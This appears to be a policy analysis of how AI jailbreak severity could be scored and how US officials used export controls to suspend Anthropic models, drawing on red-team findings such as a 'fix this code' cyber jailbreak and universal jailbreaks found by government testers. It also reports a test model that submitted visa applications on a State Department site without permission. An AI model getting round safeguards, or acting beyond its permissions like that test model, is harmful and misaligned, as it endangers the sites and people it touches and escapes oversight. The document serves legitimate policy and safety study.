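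A decision tree for jailbreaks might include questions about whether other available models give the same help, whether anyone is already using the technique in attacks, and whether the developer can block it within days. The possible actions might be a routine fix, access for approved users only, and suspension. Such a tree would fill the largest gap in the companies' scales, which do not cover what a government should do about a given score. But it would not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides would have answered the first question differently.

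### The Amazon finding, scored twice

The table below applies Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), Anthropic's draft scale, to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. The scores are illustrative, not official. The middle column assumes that Anthropic's account is right, and the right-hand column assumes that officials were right that the bypass opened up the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos.

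| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | On the government's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: three other models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight tested could write the exploit code | At or near the maximum of 4: an attacker gets abilities that no other available model has |
| Breadth | Fairly low: several vulnerabilities, in code that the researchers chose or wrote | High: the technique works for most kinds of attack |
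| Ease of weaponization | Mixed: the prompt was simple, but the researchers built the test scripts partly by hand | Unclear, because officials described no steps; high if users can simply strip the guardrails away |
| Discoverability | Zero or the full score, depending on how the rater reads the rule | The same problem, although five other companies reportedly found the workaround too |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

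Discoverability is hard to score because two careful raters could agree on every fact and still choose opposite ends of the axis. One could give Amazon's technique a zero because Amazon had reported it privately. The other could give it the full score because any programmer might type "fix this code", which made the technique effectively public.

That disagreement doesn't matter if Anthropic's account is right, because scoring stops when capability gain is zero. If the government's account is right, the finding is serious even if the technique takes some skill to use. Almost all of the difference between the two results therefore comes from capability gain.

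Because scoring stops when capability gain is zero, a one-point disagreement on that axis could also determine whether a finding needs a special response. A rater might decide that Fable 5 gave attackers a slight advantage because it found the bugs a little faster than the other models, and score capability gain at 1. The other axes would then count, and a technique this easy to use could end up well above CJS-0, which requires no special response. The Frontier Model Forum's draft should make such a disagreement matter less, because it limits the final rating when capability gain is low.

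### What the comparison has to measure

Anthropic's score of zero depends on a comparison that, by Katie Moussouris' account, used code with known or planted vulnerabilities. A test that weak and strong models all pass cannot show how much more the strong ones can do. Anthropic's results are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show whether the same trick would have worked on much harder code, where Fable 5 might have found vulnerabilities that the other models missed.

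A rater therefore has to decide whether to score the demonstrated output or everything the technique could produce. Anthropic does not clearly settle this in its draft. In its Log4Shell examples, it scores one particular discovery, but Anthropic also writes that a jailbreak would be dangerous if it let Fable reliably find types of vulnerability that no other model can. A more informative test in June would have used "fix this code" on software containing flaws that only Mythos 5 was known to find. If Fable 5 had found them, the government's account would have looked much stronger.

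The people who run the comparison also have to choose which tools count. They might include a rival model that normally refuses such requests, or include it only if they can jailbreak it too. They might give each model one attempt or fifty. These choices can all be reasonable and still change the score. Anthropic made these choices itself in June, and nobody has published any that the NSA made.

Even well-informed people disagree about the general baseline. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, contrasts a Wall Street Journal headline announcing that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity with a blunt denial from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. A rater who believed the headline would score many jailbreaks of Anthropic's models lower than a rater who believed Mowshowitz would.

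There is little direct evidence on how well experts estimate capability gain. The closest comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), which had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, discuss their disagreements, and estimate again. Some were much more confident than others. That study concerned AI's help in general, and rating a jailbreak might be easier because the rater has output to examine.

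Replacing the abstract 0-to-4 score with an estimate of time saved might help. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a biology exercise in which Anthropic had graders estimate how long people would need to reproduce the participants' work without the model. They estimated 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. If one rater thinks a jailbreak saves an attacker two days and another thinks it saves twenty, they at least know what they disagree about. But somebody still has to decide how many days are too many, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes such decisions by "vibes".

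Companies are already using severity ratings to reassure the public. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". To check that statement properly, outsiders would need to know which jailbreaks Anthropic rated and what it compared them with.

### A rival scale with no baseline

The bug bounty programme 0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI models, avoids the baseline problem by leaving the baseline out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

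JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies with models the technique works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects it works for. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's published example, a technique works on models from 3 of 5 companies, on 7 of 10 models and for 2 of 3 subjects, with an average fidelity of 0.8. The weighted values are 0.15, 0.105, 0.20 and 0.24, which add up to 0.695, so the technique scores 6.95 out of 10.

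Raters should find it easier to agree on a JEF score than on a CJS score. Three of the four terms in a JEF score are simple proportions, and software measures the fourth by checking how much forbidden content a model has produced (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). Two people who run the same prompts on the same models should get nearly the same result, even if they distrust each other.

However, JEF does not measure what an attacker gains. Suppose a prompt gets every tested model to explain a textbook SQL injection attack perfectly, but works for nothing else. BV, BM and FD would all be 1 and RT would be 0, giving a score of 7.0, slightly above 0DIN's own example. Under CJS the same finding would score zero, because anyone can read about the attack in a tutorial. The example is hypothetical because 0DIN's five standard tests cover drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter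 of Harry Potter, but not hacking.

The two scales treat the same fact in opposite ways. A technique's JEF score rises when it works on more companies' models, since more products need fixing, but its CJS score falls if other companies' models already give attackers the same help. If Amazon's prompt had bypassed the safeguards of all eight models that Anthropic tested, its JEF score would have been higher, yet Anthropic used the eight models' matching output to argue that the finding was minor.

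0DIN makes one allowance for weak models by rejecting techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, which it considers too willing to break the rules. This screens out jailbreaks that are too easy, but doesn't assess whether the output would be useful to a criminal.

JEF suits a bounty programme, which has to pay many researchers consistently for techniques that get past safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for recalling a model. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that the programme had counted eleven jailbreaks before the Amazon finding became public, and planned to count again when Fable 5 returned. A government that acted on the count alone could have recalled Fable 5 over any of the eleven without knowing whether the technique was dangerous.

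### When the baseline moves

A drawback of keeping the baseline in the score is that ratings go out of date as other models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newest models then exceeded even the faster trend. At a doubling every 4.7 months, abilities grow almost sixfold in a year, so a jailbreak that gave attackers a large advantage in January could give them very little by December.

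In late September 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could automate exploits about as well as Claude Mythos. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Google Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. On a harder test, GLM-5.3's success rate was 4% and Mythos's was 6%, while two other leading open-weight models scored zero.

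If the government's account of the June jailbreak was right, the finding would have scored near the top of the scale that month. By October, a rater who included GLM-5.3 in the baseline would have had to score the same jailbreak much lower, at least for writing exploits. Yet the danger to a hospital would not have fallen, because attackers would have had two ways to get the same help.

This also exposes a conflict in the Forum's draft. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard qualifies for the top score on capability gain, but also for a zero, because it offers nothing beyond existing models. The Forum could fix this by stating which rule takes priority.

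What counts as available also depends on the attacker. Running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed on one's own machines takes a lot of computing power, which a foreign intelligence service has but a teenager does not. A lighter version of the model can build exploits for known bugs for about $20, but that does not help someone looking for unknown ones. Raters with different attackers in mind will use different baselines, and neither draft scale seems to specify which attacker to assume.

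A developer can also change what counts as a jailbreak. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Finding bugs was a large part of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and that part of their finding would now be a normal feature. The same isn't true of generating exploits, since Anthropic still means to block the most dangerous uses.

Raters could avoid some of this confusion by attaching a date and a list of tools to every score. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes a similar practice at the security lab Irregular, whose FrontierCyber test has AI models try to break into real systems. Irregular records the exact targets, software versions, scoring rules and time with each result. For jailbreaks, a neutral body could publish a standard baseline every three months, naming the models and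 tools that raters must use. An official could then tell whether a score had dropped because the developer fixed something or because a competitor released a better model. The official could also keep the original score on record, to avoid treating an old danger as acceptable only because it had become common.

### A trial that would answer the question

No published trial from 2026 appears to have had several people score the same jailbreaks independently and compared the scores. Related work suggests that agreement will take effort. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, found that existing jailbreak tests often label attacks inconsistently and that organisations test different sets of attacks. It has published a classification that puts every attack in exactly one category, which should help people agree on a jailbreak's type but not on how dangerous it is.

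The Forum plans to test its draft on various jailbreaks, so it could run the missing trial of rater agreement before it finalises the scale. It might choose 40 jailbreaks, from trivial to alarming, including several borderline ones like Amazon's. About 30 raters from AI companies, government agencies and independent security firms would work alone, scoring each jailbreak from its prompts, full output and date.

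The most useful step would be to divide the raters randomly into two groups. One would receive finished comparison tests that a neutral laboratory had run on a fixed list of models. The other would choose and run its own comparisons, as Anthropic did in June. If raters in the first group agreed with each other much more than those in the second, the baseline would be the main source of disagreement, and a shared testing laboratory would help more than better definitions. If both groups disagreed about equally, the scale itself would need work.

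Raters would also need more guidance than a general description of each axis. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of AI safeguards, has a separate marking scheme for every question. The trial's organisers could similarly have experts write down in advance what a severe output would look like for each type of attack. They could also replace judgement with measurement where possible, as FAR.AI did by pricing the search for a universal jailbreak.

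The raters should score some of the jailbreaks again six months later, once with the old baseline and once with a new one. Changes under the old baseline would show how inconsistent the raters were, as in the CVSS survey. Any further change under the new baseline would mostly show how fast the ratings go out of date.

For a government, overall agreement matters less than agreement about the level that would trigger action. Suppose officials suspend access to a model at CJS-4, and each rater independently puts one jailbreak in ten on the wrong side of that line. Two raters would then disagree about suspension in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). That might be tolerable if a third rater could break the tie within a day, but not if the first score took effect immediately.

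The trial should also have each company's employees rate jailbreaks of their own models and of their competitors' models. If they consistently scored jailbreaks of their own models lower than the independent raters did, a government would have good reason to use outside raters. The trial would probably understate the bias in a real dispute, because nobody in it would expect to lose a product over the score.

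## Would shared rules hold the government back?

Officials could still take a model offline even if every rater agreed on its score. Lutnick's June letter relied on powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in 2018, and a scale written by companies cannot remove those powers, though it could make officials less inclined to use them.

### The powers behind the June order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software and technology leave the country. Usually the department's Bureau of Industry and Security puts an item on a public list. But it can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letter takes effect at once and lets the bureau avoid the delay of a public rulemaking.

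Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had fairly regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often as a first step towards a public restriction. But nobody had used one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a product.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation for cases where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground an odd match, because the regulation concerns a defined set of countries and the letter covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic therefore needed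 a licence to serve even a French student in Boston.

### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds depend on treating a foreigner's use of a model as an export. A user in Toronto who sends a request to Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes this as access to a capability crossing the border without the technology itself leaving the country.

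The Commerce Department itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of access, using cloud software remotely, is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website in June. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a "release" of it.

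The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick sent his letter. Critics ask why the House would vote to grant a power that the department already had. The vote is decent evidence that the department lacked the power, but not proof, since Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove a doubt.

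The government has two answers. The first concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks Fable 5 enough questions can copy part of its ability, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic has often complained about foreign laboratories doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Under the export rules, showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled person could work backwards from the program to the code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with a model an export.

 

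The government's other argument is closer to what officials feared. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers. A working exploit sent to a hacker abroad would fit that definition fairly well. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with hacking. To defend a total ban with this argument, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed in June about whether the filters could do so, and a credible severity rating could therefore have mattered in court.

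Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* quotes an export lawyer who finds the government's case persuasive. On this view, an official who believes foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to control under these rules, but controlling them would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some whose help the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

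The critics have the stronger argument on remote access, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A commerce secretary could therefore issue the same directive again and defend it with the same arguments.

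### What a scale and an executive order leave in place

Suppose the Frontier Model Forum finishes its scale and every rater scores a new jailbreak as low. The commerce secretary could still decide the model poses an unacceptable risk, because neither of the legal grounds used in June refers to a severity score. The developer could show the low score to a judge, a senator or a journalist, and an undecided official might find it convincing. But a high score would give officials a ready justification they lacked in June.

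Executive Order 14409 offers developers little more protection. Its clause ruling out a licensing requirement covers only the order's own review process, and a president can change or revoke an executive order. Officials even used the order against Anthropic, telling Axios that the company had failed to "honor" it, although taking part was supposed to be voluntary.

David Sacks said on X that the order was meant only for models with a real step up in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not for routine new versions, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Developers would find that distinction useful if it were in the order.

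Refusing to regulate may also make sudden orders more likely. Just Security points out that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off directives to use. An official who lacks the power to demand a fix within a week, or to limit a model to approved users for a month, may instead send a letter that cuts off everyone's access to the model.

### What would bind officials

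Congress could restrain officials most firmly by passing a statute that lists the grounds for stopping a model, limits how long an emergency order lasts and lets the developer go to court. But most of the bills in circulation would give the government more power. A Senate draft from September would place a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the dispute over hosted models in the government's favour.

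A law that gives officials a new power restrains them only if it also stops them from using their existing powers to get around it. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge to halt a model. That would do little to protect developers if the department could send an export letter instead.

A published rule would be quicker to make than a statute. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical features that worry it under an existing holding category for newly controlled items. Agencies generally have to follow their own rules until they change them, and developers could check their models against the rule before launch. The rule would also apply to every developer, which would make it harder to single one out. But Commerce could rewrite the rule, and could still send letters about models that the rule did not cover.

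Courts can cancel an unlawful order, but the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary judicial review of government agencies. A challenger therefore usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Courts are also slow, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks, before any judge had ruled. A developer that will soon need the department's cooperation for its next model has another reason not to sue, and in this case the plaintiff was a customer.

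In practice, the main restraint on officials in June was the political and economic harm of keeping the models offline. Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Foreign politicians were already voicing such doubts. Bracy reported that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. In August, five Democratic senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones depended on a "black-box" process. They asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The prospect of such harm can shorten an intervention,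 but it did not prevent this one.

### The launches since August

The government finished its confidential review framework at the start of August. The main launches since then have gone more smoothly than those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, as far as the public can tell.

| Model | Government review | Delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 3) | Yes, before release | No government delay reported; OpenAI paused work that fell short of its own security rules |
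| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, September) | Unclear | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unclear | OpenAI decided in late September not to release it |
| A top Google model (by early October) | Yes, according to Axios' sources | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 9) | Unclear, though Anthropic promised in June to give early access to models that advance the frontier | None reported |
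| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, by mid-November) | Unclear | None reported |

The reviews seem to have become routine for the largest developers. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages them and had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. The table has so many gaps because nobody has to disclose a review, as CBS News noted.

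No forced withdrawal like June's has come to light since. The new process may be working, since officials now see a model's flaws before the public gets it. Alternatively, companies may be quietly changing their plans when officials object. In mid-September the government was still telling companies which early customers it had cleared, so it still influenced who gets a model first.

Half a dozen launches are weak evidence. June became a crisis because of a serious disagreement about a flaw in a model already on sale. No comparable dispute has become public since, so nobody can yet know whether officials would now wait for a test result before acting.

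### The October reporting mandate

The next confrontation was over an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications without permission through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

The White House's new AI task force told developers to report such incidents and fix them, in a statement that Axios reported on October 9. President Trump had set up the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, five days earlier. The task force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but the coverage mentions no penalty or way of checking compliance. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the move a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power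 over AI companies.

The mandate's legal force is doubtful. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force's leader, Jay Clayton, was still presenting the visa incident a week later as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, which would make little sense if reporting were already compulsory. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that Clayton also told CNBC the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Both agencies can enforce existing laws, but they cannot punish a company merely for ignoring a White House statement.

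The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, it discussed no new laws or rules but agreed to develop a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. It also commissioned a study of AI risks and has until February 2027 to finish its work.

That notification system is the most obvious place to use a shared severity scale. Developers find far too many jailbreaks for officials to read about them all, and a rule such as "report everything rated high or above within 24 hours" would be easy to follow. But it would also give companies a reason to rate their jailbreaks just below the threshold, especially if the officials who receive the reports can take a model off the market. A partial answer comes from aviation, where American pilots can report their own unintentional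 mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so promptly. The task force could offer AI developers something similar, such as a few days to fix a reported jailbreak before anyone considers a suspension.

Officials responded more mildly in October than in June, even though this time a model had done something on a government website. Clayton said they told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Officials may have learned from June that a recall is a clumsy remedy. But the visa applications came from a test model, so there may have been no public product to recall.

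### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Trump and six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies developing frontier models should have:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
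- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method, according to Business Standard. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

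The White House announced on December 3 that, by December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will therefore start work about a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies could include the Forum's jailbreak scale in those standards, but the White House has not asked them to.

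The accord may have more force against companies than its critics expect. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, told Curi that outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. A company could be sued for misleading investors if it assured them its controls worked while its auditor was telling the board they didn't. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor added that the government should still be able to verify the audits and take enforcement action.

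But all of these commitments fall on the companies. The government has not promised to wait for an auditor's findings before restricting a model, to explain its reasons or to end a restriction by a certain date. The accord therefore adds supervision but leaves the government free to improvise. The task force improvised the October mandate too, announcing it in response to one company's incident before holding its first official meeting. Officials now have milder options than an export order, such as asking for a report or questioning an auditor. They may well try those first, but they aren't required to.

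### When self-regulation keeps the government away

Economists have studied whether an industry can avoid government rules by regulating itself. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that citizens who want a law against pollution have to spend money and effort on organising, hiring experts and lobbying. If the industry cleans up enough by itself, a law would add too little to be worth it.

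Suppose a law would bring citizens benefits worth $30 million, and lobbying for it would cost them $10 million. If the industry does nothing, they will lobby and end up $20 million better off. If the industry voluntarily provides benefits worth $21 million, the law would add only $9 million, so they won't lobby. Both sides gain, because the citizens end up $1 million better off than they would have with the law, and the industry avoids providing the remaining $9 million in benefits. But if lobbying cost $40 million, the citizens would never lobby, and the industry would have no reason to do anything. On this theory, companies regulate themselves when the threat of a law is credible.

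Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on toxic chemical emissions across American states. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily citizens could organise, and found that companies cut their emissions more where membership was higher.

The White House Accord fits this pattern fairly well. The companies signed it while Congress was considering several bills and after an alarming series of accidents. The Democrats' victory in November made a law more likely, which should encourage the companies to offer more, and the December deadlines came a month later. The timing could be a coincidence, because the task force had been planning to implement the accord since October.

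However, promising to behave well is easier than doing so, as the chemical industry has shown. After a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to better environmental and safety practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the emissions of members and non-members. It found that members did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that dirtier companies could join for the good reputation and then do little, because the programme had no real penalties.

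Membership was not random, so the study cannot show exactly what the same companies would have done without the programme. Its findings are still a warning for the accord, which also lacks penalties of its own. The accord does require outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not have in those years, but each company chooses its own auditor.

### Industry bodies with a regulator behind them

The nuclear industry has done better. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and grade every plant. The institute shares the grades with the heads of the other utilities but not with the public, and utilities pay more to insure a plant with a bad grade. They take this seriously because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI companies are in a similar position,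 since officials who lose patience with one developer may restrict the rest.

Peer pressure was not always enough, according to Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's criticism helped to force out the utility's top executives only after that order.

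FINRA, the stockbrokers' body that Hassabis wants to copy, depends even more on the government. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join it. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules. An AI company could leave the accord when the rules became inconvenient and suffer little more than embarrassment, but a broker can't leave FINRA so easily.

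These examples suggest that self-regulation works when somebody with legal power will step in if it fails. They give much less support to the idea that self-regulation keeps that power from being used. The regulator closed Peach Bottom even though the plant belonged to a respected industry institute.

### Why an emergency order is different

The economic theory is about how an industry can prevent a new law, which takes many people years of effort to pass. But in June, Lutnick already had the legal power he wanted and needed only to sign a letter. In the example above, that would be like cutting the cost of lobbying from $10 million to almost nothing. The industry would have to provide nearly $30 million in benefits to keep the citizens from lobbying.

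Lawmakers also tend to respond to an industry's general behavior, while an emergency order is a response to a single event. If shared rules led every developer to fix nine out of ten serious jailbreaks within a day, Congress might reasonably conclude that no law was needed, but the tenth jailbreak could still lead to an order. Good conduct makes such an event rarer but cannot rule it out, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

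Shared rules can still reduce the risk of a hasty order. Officials who receive a rating and a comparison with other models within hours have less reason to fear the worst. Agreed temporary measures would let them act without ordering a recall. An official who ignored a low rating from an independent laboratory would also have more to explain to Congress and allies afterwards. These benefits depend on officials wanting to know how risky the model is. The rules would do little to restrain an official who distrusted the developer or wanted to punish it.

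Securities law has a firmer limit on government intervention. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares without a hearing if it thinks investors are in danger, even when brokers have behaved well, but by statute the suspension can last only ten business days. In the 1970s, when the limit was ten days, the SEC kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the law did not allow this. A ten-day limit on export letters would have changed little for Fable 5, which returned around the time the limit would have expired, at the end of June 2026. It would matter much more to a developer whose negotiations with the government went badly.

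## Does review before launch find the dangers, and what does it cost?

There is little published evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether testing a model before launch makes anyone safer, but it is fairly consistent. Government testers kept finding flaws, companies fixed many of them, and the testers then found more.

### What government testers have found

In July 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the session and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attack using the flaws worked about half the time, and the company fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the version already on sale, so one of the best-documented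 successes of government testing came after launch.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started earlier in the process. From May to August 2025, it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while the company was preparing and releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed, let it see the safety monitor's reasoning, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

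AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI retrained classifiers, fixed faults in the product and changed how it enforced its rules. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Trying to find a universal jailbreak now set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they found one.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers before launch and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, rather than just patching the specific vulnerability. The company doesn't say whether it did this before or after launch.

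The 2026 results are less reassuring. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI produced a fix, but AISI couldn't check it because of a configuration problem, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

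OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 more heavily than any of its earlier models. Four private firms attacked the safeguards for over a month, starting on June 3, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the public launch. AISI tested the model in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, says the company worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

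AISI found jailbreaks faster than a criminal could, because its testers could read the exact rules and see in real time what the classifiers flagged. But its results suggest that outside experts can find jailbreaks that a developer's automated search misses. OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of graphics chip (GPU) time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found got past the full safeguards on only 10% of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI made changes. AISI's testers found jailbreaks that could get the model to carry out long hacking tasks, apparently without making it less skilled.

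The government let GPT-5.6 launch anyway. Forkast, a trade publication, contrasts this with the withdrawal of Fable 5 over what may have been a less severe flaw. The cases differ because OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks before launch, and Anthropic considers the model behind Fable 5 better at hacking than GPT-5.6. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

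The effort a jailbreak takes is therefore more informative than whether one exists. AISI tested two models released six months apart and, for certain kinds of request, needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one as the other. Reviewers could compare launches by the effort required, and developers could try to increase it.

Staged release also gives outsiders time to find problems that a narrow review would miss. After GPT-5.6's restricted preview began, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested how the strongest version, Sol, handled biology questions. Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 would not have revealed this weakness.

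### What the public cannot see

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified facilities. But NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* includes no results and no count of the flaws developers fixed.

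NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for details of the improvements. The public therefore knows about CAISI's successes mainly from the companies it tests, which can choose what to mention.

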